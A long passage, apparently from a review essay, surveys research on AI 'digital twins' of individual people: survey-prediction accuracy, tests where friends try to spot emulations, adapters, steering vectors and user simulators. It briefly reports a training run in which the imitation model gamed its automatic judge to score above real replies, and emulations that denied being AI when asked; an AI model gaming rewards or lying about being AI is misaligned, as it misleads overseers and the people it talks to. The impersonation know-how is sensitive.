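The last of these matters a great deal for emulation, because a replica has to make the same mistakes as its target. Zhang and Ma, at Nanjing University, found examples when they reran tasks from Twin-2K-500 on several newer models. People's estimates tend to drift toward an unrelated number they have just seen, but when asked for the number of African countries, twins running on the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the refusal rates Zhang and Ma report for twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, depending on the model.

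Park and colleagues tested their own twins for all five distortions. On the GSS, twins built from demographics matched the default answer 75% of the time and the person's answer 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the default 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. These twins also agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, and had no noticeable partisan lean. The gaps in accuracy between richer and poorer people and between more and less educated people narrowed, but the gap by religious attendance didn't.

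The twins were still hyper-rational in the games. Participants put 74% of their money into a shared pot, while the default model put in 50% and the twins with the most personal data put in 56%. The exception was a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. The default model always cooperated, and twins built from demographics did so 98% of the time. The twins with the most data cooperated 70% of the time, much closer to the participants' 64%.

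### Why the two studies point different ways

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "correlation". Park and colleagues' headline correlations for personality and the games run across questions for each person, and Peng and colleagues' run across people for each question. The difference is easiest to see with invented answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 7 | 4 | 1 |
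| Second person | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Both twins | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The twins' answers correlate perfectly with each person's across questions, because both people rate the first question highest and the third lowest. But the twins give everyone the same answers, so they can't predict how one person differs from another. A model can score well across questions using only general knowledge, such as the fact that most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic.

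Park and colleagues report both kinds of correlation in their supplement, and the ones across questions are much higher. For the interview twins, the personality correlation is 0.83 across questions and 0.56 across people. For the games, the correlations are 0.48 and 0.11. Zhang and Ma found the same pattern, with correlations across people mostly below 0.30.

But this can't be the whole explanation. On the GSS, the best of Park's twins had a correlation across people of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes/no questions. Park and colleagues used a type of correlation based on estimated underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation, but it would hardly raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.64.

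The questions probably explain more. Many GSS questions have been in use for decades, and the model's training text must contain a lot of discussion of the results. Park's data were also more closely related to the questions. The interview covered politics, religion and work, and a twin built from survey answers could predict someone's view of sex before marriage from their view of sex between teenagers. Peng's twins had to predict opinions about online advertising from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

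The results within each study support this. Park's twins did badly on the games, for which the interview contained almost nothing relevant. Peng's twins reproduced the well-known tendency to stick with a preselected option on a classic published task, but not on a new one. Zhang and Ma found that a subset of answers relevant to personality predicted personality almost as well as the complete data. Accuracy depends on whether the person has already revealed something close to the question. For Nadia, three texts about places may be more useful than hundreds of answers about other things.

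The choice of model explains less. Moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park's twins on the GSS by about four points, but it helped the twins built from demographics about as much. The best twins led the demographic ones by 12.1 points with the old model and 12.4 with the new one. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and their best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Opus 5.5 is newer than any of these and might do better on their tasks, but a better model seems to raise all scores by similar amounts and add little to the value of the personal data.

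Park and two of his co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a stake in the result. The revised paper nevertheless makes more cautious claims than the first version, and its results for the games agree with Peng's conclusion.

### Low error without personal information

Nadia has supplied ordinary writing, not an interview or questionnaire answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model can predict from such writing. The study used 125 Facebook users who had shared their Big Five scores and their posts, which averaged 867 words per person. GPT-4 and three small open-weight models read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. Each model also filled it in without reading any posts.

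With the posts, the twins predicted openness on a scale from 1 to 5 with an average error of 0.50 using GPT-4 and 0.49 using Google's Gemma, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But Gemma and Meta's Llama both had an error of 0.47 without the posts. Random draws are also easy to beat, because always guessing the population average usually gives a smaller error.

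The posts helped in some cases. With them, Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68. But random draws had an error of 0.75, so the posts may have done little more than correct a bad default. Longer samples of a person's writing didn't steadily reduce the error. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might predict more accurately from the same posts.

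Di Cursi and colleagues then looked at people with unusual scores. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The typical user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everybody as fairly open would produce the same pattern, looking accurate on average while being wrong about nearly everyone who wasn't open to new things.

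## 2023 to 2026: can people who know the target tell the difference?

People who know the target can judge a twin's style, facts, opinions and judgement all at once. A sister who has talked with the target for years can notice a wrong fact, an odd joke or a missing complaint without being told what to check. A questionnaire can show that a twin holds the wrong opinions, but not whether it would fool her. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups ran tests with judges who knew the target. The results vary a lot with who the judges are and what they are allowed to see and ask.

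### Experts on a philosopher

The earliest test used judges who knew the target's writing. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each, without selecting for quality. Judges saw the five answers to each question together and chose the one they thought Dennett had written.

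According to the researchers' 2023 preprint, the 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. The researchers had expected 80%, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs who took the test did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

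The 51% understates how well the experts did, because each had four fakes to reject. If the fakes were equally convincing, each attracted about 12% of the choices, so the experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as any single fake. With only two answers to choose from, they would then be right about 80% of the time. The later tests mostly used two candidates, so 80% is the figure to compare them with.

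Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that their experiment isn't a Turing test, since the judges couldn't ask questions. It also differs from emulating a private person, because few people leave that much edited prose and GPT-3 had probably been trained on text by or about Dennett before the fine-tuning. But the study showed that long familiarity with someone's writing helps a judge detect imitations less than specialists assumed. The researchers also suggested that a model might produce "supernormal" phrasing, using more of a writer's typical expressions in an answer than the writer would. Later judges complained about this.

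### Ten ordinary people

*How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (Ng, Tse and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tested imitations of people who were not in any model's training data. Ten participants each answered ten profile questions on subjects such as their education, hobbies and values, a memorable experience, how they solve problems, and the phrases they often use. The researchers gave the profiles to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo, using three published prompting methods, and to GPTs, OpenAI's tool for making custom versions of ChatGPT. None of this required training a model.

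Each target and each emulation then answered the same written questions. Half were general, such as ethical dilemmas and logic problems, and half concerned the target's own life and plans. At least seven acquaintances of each target read ten pairs of answers and chose the one they thought the target had written. On average over all seven systems, they chose the emulation's answer in 43% of pairs. The rate was lowest for GPT-3.5 with a method called Role-Play Prompting, at 37.5%, and highest for GPTs, at 48%.

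Taken at face value, the top figure nearly meets the 2016 goal, since the people were unseen, the input was only a profile, and the judges performed close to chance. But each percentage has a margin of about nine points either way, because a little over 800 judgements were spread over seven systems. The researchers also corrected the spelling, capitals and spacing before showing judges the answers, so that they would attend to the ideas. If Nadia had taken part, her lower-case texts would have become ordinary sentences. These corrections removed much of the style layer, including several of the signals that acquaintances use most.

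The emulations did best on questions about the target's future (49%) and personal experiences (49%), and worst on philosophy (37%) and problem solving (39%). The profile covered personal matters, so the model had something to work with even where friends might be expected to catch a fake most easily. On a philosophical question, it had to infer the person's view or fall back on its own default.

Ng and colleagues also tried replacing the acquaintances with language models. GPT-4 chose the generated answer as the human one 91% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 97% of the time. Both could evidently distinguish the two kinds of answer but mislabeled them. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro performed close to chance. These are old models, but the result is a reason for caution about any score that depends on an automatic judge of authorship.

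### Three-minute chats

Unlike the Hong Kong study, *IMPersona*, from a group at Princeton, had judges chat live and left typos and lower case unchanged. It had 12 targets and 114 judges who knew them, from slight acquaintances to close family. In each conversation, a judge received a topic, chatted for three minutes with either the target or an emulation, and then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The study collected more than 1,000 conversations.

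The study compared two main kinds of emulation. The first used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each prompted with one real chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages as a sample of the target's style. The second used adapters trained on the target's messages and attached to Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights.

Most of the emulations also had a memory system. A language model summarised the target's old conversations into notes, merged related notes, and then drew general statements from the merged ones. For instance, a statement about taking part in quiz competitions from 2018 to 2020 might summarise the notes on particular tournaments. During a chat, a second program read the general statements, opened the relevant ones and passed up to seven memories to the emulation.

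| | Chats in which the judge took it for the target | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt | 5.4% | 2.08 |
| o1, prompt | 12.5% | 2.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt | 25.0% | 2.90 |
| Llama, adapter, 500 examples | 25.4% | 2.97 |
| Llama, adapter, 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 3.43 |
| Llama, adapter, full history | 44.4% | 3.75 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.77 |

All the emulations in the table had the memory system. Their benchmark is the real person's 71%, not 50%.

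To compare these results with tests that offer two candidates, one can use signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well judges discriminate from how suspicious they are. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(0.705) − z(0.444) = 0.68,

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The expected share of correct choices between two candidates is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the reverse conversion, and this gives 68%. So the best adapter would have beaten the real person about 32% of the time. For the prompted Claude, the same sum gives 20%, which is about how often the Dennett model would have beaten Dennett. The conversion assumes that judges apply one standard to everybody, so it is only rough.

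A model small enough to run on a single graphics card, trained for less than five dollars, beat far more capable models that had only a prompt. The prompted models failed mainly by sounding too enthusiastic. In one chat about excuses for skipping events, Claude got the abbreviations right and wrote about a Christmas party, but the judge thought the target would never sound so excited. The adapters rarely had this problem. Their typical fault was changing the subject or their opinion halfway through a conversation, perhaps because real messages often react to events outside the chat that the training data doesn't include.

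Wrong facts hurt ratings less than one might expect. When asked about its first expensive purchase, one emulation without the memory system said it had bought a 4K camera and later given up photography. The judge couldn't remember the target being interested in photography, but still rated the emulation 6 out of 7 because its style was right.

Judges who often texted the target were better at spotting the emulations. Being close to the target in other ways didn't help, and the emulations fooled some friends and siblings who rarely texted the target. The best judges asked about the present, such as where the target was or what they thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the models denied it.

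### How much personal data an adapter needs

The average training example in *IMPersona* had about 500 tokens of conversation followed by the target's real reply of about 20 tokens. The smallest training set had 500 examples, so it held about 11,000 tokens of the target's own words, or very roughly 8,000 words. That is more than twenty times what Nadia has supplied.

With this amount, the small model did as well as Claude with a prompt. The Princeton group says it can do better than the prompted models, but the difference is half a percentage point, and each figure has a standard error of about four points. Going from 500 examples to 4,000 added about ten points, and going from there to the full history, about 13,000 examples on average, added another nine. Performance was still rising when the data ran out. The larger sets also reached further back (the smallest began in 2023 and the largest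 in 2015), so the sets differed in more than the number of messages.

The memory system added less, raising the pass rate of the adapter trained on the full history from 42.1% to 44.4%. With memory, ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on topics that called for personal knowledge but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones. The small model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. With about 100 chats per system, these differences could be due to chance, although later work suggests the same pattern.

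### Ten years of one person's messages

The *Individual Turing Test*, which a group mostly at Rutgers University published in March 2026, studied one person in more depth. A volunteer handed over about ten years of private messages, which came to 12,151 conversations after cleaning. The researchers built five emulations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model:

- one with an adapter trained on the messages
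- one that retrieved up to five old passages for each reply
- one that used a memory system called A-Mem in place of plain retrieval
- two that combined the adapter with retrieval or with A-Mem

The volunteer and the emulations answered 30 prompts from everyday chat, such as what news they had seen recently, and 30 about opinions. Judges ranked the six answers to each prompt by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

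The friends ranked the volunteer's real answers first most often, significantly ahead of the best emulation, which combined the adapter with A-Mem. The strangers preferred the answers from A-Mem without an adapter to the volunteer's own, and this difference was also highly significant. The friends ranked the emulations without an adapter as least like the volunteer. A model without an adapter tends to write complete, informative, agreeable answers, and someone who has read only a profile has no reason to think the volunteer doesn't talk like that.

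The friends ranked retrieval with an adapter above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above the adapter alone in 61%. They ranked the adapter alone above retrieval alone in 61%. These results are less certain than they look, because the analysis treats every ranking as independent even though the same seven friends made them all.

The adapter helped most in everyday chat, where being brief and informal matters, while retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. One prompt was the question Nadia's friend asked, about big cities or smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The emulation with only an adapter hedged as an assistant would, saying that it was a tough one and both had their appeal, then asking the friend's opinion. A-Mem without an adapter also hedged, leaning toward big cities but saying it sometimes wanted the quiet of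 a small town. The emulation with both took the volunteer's side in something like the volunteer's manner, saying small cities were too slow. Judges ranked this answer highest of the five, with an average position of 2.33.

The same group tested whether older messages help by building emulations from the volunteer's most recent year of messages, then the most recent two, and so on up to ten. Word overlap with the volunteer's real replies rose until about eight years and then levelled off or fell slightly, probably because old messages show habits and views that the volunteer has since dropped. Nobody ranked these versions, so it isn't clear whether friends would notice the difference between three years and eight. The result also comes from only one person, and for someone who changed jobs, countries and friends in 2022, older messages might stop helping after far fewer years.

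The strangers' preference for generated answers has since turned up in a much larger test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights to imitate people from a few of their earlier conversations. For each message, the model writes four replies. A larger model then compares each one with the person's real reply and scores it from 1 to 7 for how likely it is to be the human one. The training reward is

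r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

where s is the score. The test users had contributed nothing to the training, so this system, unlike the adapters, works for unseen people.

The researchers then showed 360 people a user's history, the real reply and a generated one, and asked which the user had written. The judges chose the generated reply 57% of the time for conversations with AI assistants and 50% of the time for Reddit comments, give or take about five points. The 57% result again suggests that the generated replies were caricatures that fit the judges' idea of the user. None of the judges were the users' friends, who might well have disagreed, as friends did in the Rutgers study.

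### Friends as rival impersonators

In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues measured how well a human could imitate the target, which none of these tests had done. Their Personal Imitation Game uses the three-player format of Turing's original. A judge chats in one room with two anonymous players, the target and a friend pretending to be the target. After ten minutes at most, the judge says which is which.

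The players discuss a set scenario, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the scenario, because a question about last year's birthday present would end the game immediately. Whoever wins a round gets money, so everyone has a reason to try.

Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds, and the impersonator fooled the judge in 13 of them (43%), which isn't distinguishable from guessing. Judges who were wrong still reported 72% confidence on average, compared with 86% for those who were right. Close friends are better at both judging and impersonating, and the closest group got every round wrong while two other close groups got every round right.

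The team then built an emulation of its lead author using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the archive, autobiography and questionnaire described earlier, without fine-tuning. Twenty of his friends, in ten pairs, played without knowing that a machine was involved. In the first round, the system played the author while one friend tried to imitate him, and the judge chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, the system competed with the author, and the judges chose it in 7 of 20 games (35%). This is close to the converted figure of 32% for the best adapter in the Princeton study.

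Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The system would have needed at least nine wins in ten games to be significantly better than a friend, and at least 15 losses in 20 games to be significantly worse than the author. Its true win rate in the last round could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, which is consistent with both a poor imitation and a perfect one.

The arrangement of the rounds makes them harder to interpret. The system always played the lead author first and his impersonator last, so every judge had read the system's messages before the final round, and half of them had just spent a round imitating the author. He also answered two chats at once, while each copy of the system answered one. He was the target, designed the system and chose the judges from his friends.

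The human baseline is also a problem, because if friends can hardly tell one another apart when they talk about elephants on roofs, a machine that also scores near 50% has passed an easy test. The Personal Imitation Game had no equivalent of the ELIZA games that Jones and Bergen used as a control. But its judges were not looking for a machine, and when the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 had suspected nothing.

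### Too much of a good thing

The interviews after these games give the clearest account of what friends notice. Friends mostly complained that the system overdid the target's style, and seldom that it had the wrong style. One judge said it overused emojis, and another kept seeing a laughing emoji followed by a sweating one. A third counted three messages that opened with "Yo bruh" and had the same format. The system also used "let's gooooo" at the start of conversations, though the author usually saves it for the end.

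This exaggeration probably arises because a style profile lists someone's distinctive traits, such as a catchphrase, but rarely includes how often or when they appear. A model that tries to follow the whole list will use every item as soon as it can. This fits Sawant's finding that texts written from bloggers' profiles showed more of the listed traits than the bloggers' own posts did. A prompted emulation of Nadia would probably describe something as going "feral" in every conversation, though she used the word once in forty texts.

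It can happen in training too. In early runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the model learned to write replies that the automatic judge scored as more human than the real ones, so their formula gives no extra reward for a score above 5.

Judges in the Personal Imitation Game also complained about missing behavior. One called a player incompetent and got no reaction, although the author would have pushed back. Another thought the author would have been more proactive about the scenario. One message replied to everything at once, like a closing summary. Assistant models have these habits, but the prompt may have contributed, because it told the system to stay on topic. The system also repeated itself, although the prompt forbade repeated messages.

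The system seldom invented facts about the author, but it rarely used true ones either. One judge identified the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had gone for a bachelor party. The system, in the same conversation, missed the reference. It also brought up, unprompted, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the judge wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. The conversation was about a runaway train, and a search for passages similar to it would be unlikely to return one about a bachelor party.

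People also talk differently to different people, which makes them harder to emulate. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' system was polite and reserved when given only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with his family, and aggressively flirty when given only his Tinder messages. The final version drew on six platforms and had no setting for who it was talking to. Li and colleagues had tried to solve this in 2016 with a vector for the listener, but the newer systems mostly rely on whatever the search returns.

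Judges can also learn what to look for. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle school students played an online game in which teams of three to five chatted with an equal number of AI doubles of themselves and voted out the suspected machines. The doubles ran on GPT-4o mini and copied each player's style from that player's messages during the game. On the second day, they also had details from a worksheet, such as the slang a student used. The students got better at the game even as their doubles became more personal, because they stopped judging by language and started relying on what they knew about one another. The judges in the Princeton study didn't improve, even though they found out after each chat whether they had been right. They had less time to learn, though, with three minutes per chat and a new partner every time.

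Shared knowledge is a friend's strongest signal, and most of the tests limited its use. The Hong Kong judges couldn't ask questions, the Rutgers judges ranked answers to fixed prompts, and the Illinois rules banned questions about the past. But in another way, imitation is easier in real life, because a friend who gets a text from Nadia's number has no reason to suspect anything, whereas the Princeton judges knew that half the task was to catch a machine.

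### What a larger test would need

The Dennett study, the two university studies with several targets, the Rutgers study and the Personal Imitation Game cover 25 targets in total, and three of the five studies had only one target. The judges were mostly young, educated and used to computers. In the Princeton study they were largely computer science students in their early twenties, and all 20 of the author's friends were men, most of them engineers, researchers or founders. These judges may be better than most people at spotting AI writing, or more used to reading it.

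The models are also old. The newest one that any acquaintance judged was the December 2024 version of o1, two years older than the models of late 2026. Stronger models would probably make better use of a long archive and contradict themselves less. They are less certain to lose the enthusiasm and agreeableness that gave the prompted models away, since developers train for those traits on purpose. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote such long and hedged replies that it scored little better than a small untrained model.

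A better test would need more judgements. Researchers need about 85 independent games to show reliably that judges choose an emulation 35% of the time rather than 50%, and nearly 800 to distinguish 45% from 50%. Showing that an emulation is as good as the real person also takes about 800. Games are not independent if one friend plays ten of them or if they all concern one target, so the number of targets matters even more. The targets should also differ in age, language and texting style, and shouldn't be the people who built the system.

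Such a test also needs controls. Wellyanto and colleagues want to test a version of their system without the personal archive, because the model's general ability to chat might explain much of its success. They would then remove the archive, the autobiography, the style profile and the personality scores one at a time, with new judges for each version. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside*, a theoretical paper on cloned personalities, that removing one part at a time is not enough because the parts interact. For example, taking away memory also changes how a character comes across. He proposes testing random combinations of parts and estimating the interactions directly.

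Brunet also defines a score that would make different tests easier to compare. For a choice between two candidates, it is

I = 1 − |2a − 1|,

where a is the share of choices that are right. A perfect emulation gets 1, and the system that played against its author gets 0.70. The absolute value handles judges who are consistently wrong. Strangers who choose the generated reply 57% of the time are right 43% of the time, and the score is 0.86, not more than 1, because they can still tell the two apart. He would report it separately for strangers, colleagues and spouses, since each group knows different things about the target.

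The tests with acquaintances didn't reproduce the newcomer's situation either. The Hong Kong emulations had a short profile but no sample conversation, while the emulations in the Princeton study, the Rutgers study and the Personal Imitation Game had thousands of messages. Nobody has given an emulation a few lines of profile and forty texts, then let the person's friends talk to it freely.

The other gap is the length of the tests, since the longest conversation in any of these studies lasted ten minutes. Brunet notes that nobody has run a long-term test with clones. He would vary the length of the test and the number of messages separately, because ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week would expose different faults. Researchers would also record how long each judge took to notice something wrong, instead of asking for one guess at the end. With many messages in a week,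 an emulation is likely to repeat or contradict itself. Over six months, it falls out of date as the target's life changes. If Nadia changes wards in April, an emulation built in March will still be complaining about the old one in September.

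## 2025 and 2026: sounding like someone and judging like them

Friends who caught an emulation usually noticed something wrong with the way it talked, but fixing that may not make it judge as the person would. If Nadia met a stranger at a party, her emulation might reproduce her side of the conversation quite well and still be wrong about whether she would want to see the stranger again.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested these two abilities separately. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between strangers. Each call lasted at least 25 minutes, and afterwards both people rated how much they liked each other on a scale from 1 to 7. Many of the 1,456 participants had made several calls, so the researchers could build a person's AI twin from some calls and check it against another.

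They set aside 355 calls with no participants in common, which gave them 710 people to emulate. Each twin was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its prompt contained the person's age, sex, education and Big Five scores, along with three excerpts of about 400 words from their other calls. For each call, the twins of the two participants then held a first conversation of their own. Each pair did this four times with each of four versions of the twins, for a total of 5,680 conversations.

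After each conversation, the plain model answered the liking question for each person. The researchers averaged the two answers and computed a rank correlation with the real average, which measures how closely the ranking of pairs in simulation matched their ranking in reality. The same model also read the real calls, to show how much it could have learned from a perfect simulation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with real liking | Calls in which a speaker repeated a whole sentence |
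|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.242 | |
| Questionnaires and past ratings | 0.330 | |
| Twin's prompt, no conversation | 0.218 | |
| Conversation between plain twins | 0.277 | 6% |
| Twins with an adapter | 0.129 | 74% |
| Twins with a steering vector | 0.004 | 38% |
| Twins with both | 0.094 | 69% |
| Real call | 0.321 | 0% |

The plain twins' conversations predicted liking almost as accurately as the real calls did, and the difference of 0.044 could be due to chance. The correlation vanished when the model read a simulated conversation between a different pair, so what the twins talked about mattered.

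Neither correlation is high, though, and an ordinary statistical model using questionnaires and past ratings did better than both. The simulated conversations contained some information this model lacked, but adding them improved its predictions by only 0.026, which is not significant.

### Who liked whom more

A pair's average rating shows whether the call went well but is a poor measure of either person's judgement, since two friendly people will usually have a pleasant call. In 223 of the 355 pairs, one person liked the other more than they were liked in return. The twins correctly identified that person in only 53 to 54% of these pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing, while predictions from the people's past ratings alone were right in 56%. The twins also rated much more harshly, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 against the people's 6.0.

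Ye and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt giving the person's average past rating. This moved the twins' average rating to 5.71 and nearly halved their error. But the twins mostly copied the number instead of weighing it against what happened in the call. When the prompt gave somebody else's average, the correlation between the twins' ratings and the person's own fell from 0.284 to 0.005.

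A small regression model did better. It was fitted on 574 other real calls and combined the person's questionnaire and past ratings with the twin's answers to seven questions after each call, such as whether it had felt liked and would talk to the partner again. On the simulated conversations, it reached a correlation of 0.378 with real liking, against 0.330 for the statistical model. In a comparison planned in advance to isolate the value of the twin's answers, the researchers found a gain of 0.056, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The regression also picked who liked whom more about 61% of the time, but this came from the person's history, since the result was the same without the twin's answers.

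A chat between strangers with nothing at stake is also easy to simulate. In a pilot study of 1,030 negotiating pairs, the same model predicted liking at 0.523 from the real negotiations but at only 0.159 from negotiations between twins. How much people like a negotiator probably depends on the offers they make, and Park and colleagues found that personal data hardly helped predict what people do with money.

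*Work Agents (2026)*, which covers AI systems for professional work, distinguishes competence from personal fidelity. Two good analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they accept different trade-offs, so a twin can give excellent advice that its target would never give. The paper proposes testing twins on decisions the person has already made, and comparing them with an assistant that knows only the person's preferences. For Nadia, this would mean collecting friends' past requests for her advice, hiding her replies and having the twin answer.

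### Pushing a model toward one person's style

Making the twins talk more like their targets did not help. In the planned test, twins with both an adapter and a steering vector scored 0.077 lower than plain twins, a difference that could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues then fixed several faults and reran everything, treating this second round as exploratory because they had already seen the outcomes. In the second round, shown in the table above, the gap grew to 0.183 and was statistically significant.

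A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. As the model processes text, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Steering adds the vector to the hidden state at one layer while the model generates text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, give a simple recipe for one person's vector:

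1. Take each message xᵢ that the person answered, and their real reply yᵢ.
2. Have a general model write its own reply ŷᵢ to the same message.
3. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden state h at the last token of each.
4. Average the differences over all n replies: s = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)].
5. While writing as the person, replace h with h + αs at every new token, where α sets the strength.

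Suppose a friend asks Nadia about her trip. She replies "london was fun but i need a lie down till wednesday", while the general model replies "It was lovely, thank you! I'm looking forward to a quiet few days." Both replies describe a nice trip and a need for rest, so subtracting one from the other should remove the content and leave the style. Over forty texts, the consistent differences add up and the rest tend to cancel out. The method therefore captures style but hardly any opinions, because Nadia's view of big cities would affect only one or two of the forty differences.

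The vector takes up about 1/1,700 as much space as an adapter. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, an old model with seven billion weights. When the model paraphrased tweets in a user's style, the vector raised a word-overlap score from 0.251 to 0.283, while an adapter trained on the user lowered it to 0.234. On news headlines, the vector raised the score only from 0.040 to 0.041. If α was too large, the output broke down.

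One vector may also be too crude for a whole style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) computed a separate vector for each aspect of a writer's style, such as tone, perspective and structure. The vectors shared a common core but partly conflicted, so averaging them cancelled some of what was distinctive. Nadia's texts are both very short and slightly theatrical, and steering toward shortness could easily remove "id go feral". The paper's method reweights the conflicting parts before combining the vectors, and it beat two single-direction methods on most measures of style. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) instead uses one vector for a person's stable habits and others that the system looks up according to context.

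### Why the twins repeated themselves

With steering alone, the twins' turns were typically 18 words long, compared with 4 in the real calls, and a speaker repeated a whole sentence in 38% of calls. *A Coin Flip Per Token (2026)* explains how steering can cause this. As steering gets stronger or accumulates over many words, the hidden state moves away from anything the model produces on ordinary text, and the later layers handle it badly. Steering also makes the most natural next words less likely, and the model can start repeating a sequence instead.

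Repetition then leads to more repetition, because a language model continues whatever is in front of it. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon (2026)* measured a similar effect in long passages of fiction in the style of Joseph Conrad. A judge rated 82% of the continuations clean when the preceding text was clean, and 28% when it had already drifted or become incoherent. Two twins talking to each other are very prone to this, since each reads the other's repetitions and no human is there to change the subject.

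The adapter caused even more repetition without any steering, and Ye and colleagues don't establish why. One likely reason is that they trained it on transcribed speech, in which many turns are only a few words long. A model that has learned to write short, common phrases will soon run out of new ones in a conversation of up to 120 turns.

Ordinary checks did not reveal these faults. In the first round, the person-specific part of each steering vector made up only 0.4% of its squared length, so all 710 twins were steered in almost the same way. This was not visible in the training error. *Steering at the Source (2026)* similarly found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict when steered text would stop making sense. Tran and colleagues try to avoid the problem by searching for a suitable steering strength for each input and rejecting any output whose ending repeats the text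 just before it.

These results limit what we can conclude about style from the twin study. Even after retraining, a person's own vector predicted their unseen speech no better than no vector, although a stranger's vector did slightly worse. All 710 people shared one adapter, so it could teach the model how people talk on video calls but not how any one of them does. Ye and colleagues accept that they tested two common ways of personalising style, not resemblance itself. Nobody has tested whether a twin that really sounded like its target would judge more like them.

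### Better style, same content

*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what fine-tuning on one person's messages changes. The researchers paid ten Americans aged 18 to 25 to message each other for 21 days, with at least 50 messages a day. Each had two partners, so the researchers could fine-tune a model on a person's chat with one partner and have it write that person's messages to the other.

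They compared each generated message with the real one. Fine-tuning raised the share of messages that matched on whether the person was reflecting on their own feelings from 62% to 77%. For asking follow-up questions and similar acts, the share rose from 40% to 62%. The error in how much empathy a message showed fell by about a third. But word overlap stayed at 0.14, and similarity of meaning rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, which isn't significant. The fine-tuned model got better at predicting when the real person would ask a question, but not what they would ask. Part of the gain may come from sounding more like people in general, because the comparison was with an unmodified model and chatbots gush more than people do.

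Putting more of the earlier conversation in the prompt didn't help, with or without fine-tuning. Performance levelled off after about three days of messages.

Researchers at Meta found another gap between style and behaviour when they built a simulator of chatbot users in general, not of named individuals. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion weights on the human side of conversations with assistants. On a benchmark called SimulatorArena, a judge model rated how closely simulated users matched real ones in style, and separately tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. The second score is the distance of the judge's accuracy from 50%, so 0 is the best score, meaning the judge did no better than guessing, and 50 is the worst.

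| Simulator | Writing style (1 to 5) | Interaction style (1 to 5) | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 48.7 |
| MIMESIS, nine billion weights | 3.70 | 3.73 | 38.7 |

The two models with the best style ratings were easier to tell from people than MIMESIS was. Style still matters somewhat, since nearly all the simulators with much lower ratings were as easy to spot as GPT-5.5. The judge could distinguish even MIMESIS from people most of the time.

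The difference also showed up in task outcomes. An AI agent handling customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82 to 84% when leading commercial models played the users. Real users leave things out, change their minds and ignore questions. Assistant models playing users are too cooperative, even when their wording is realistic.

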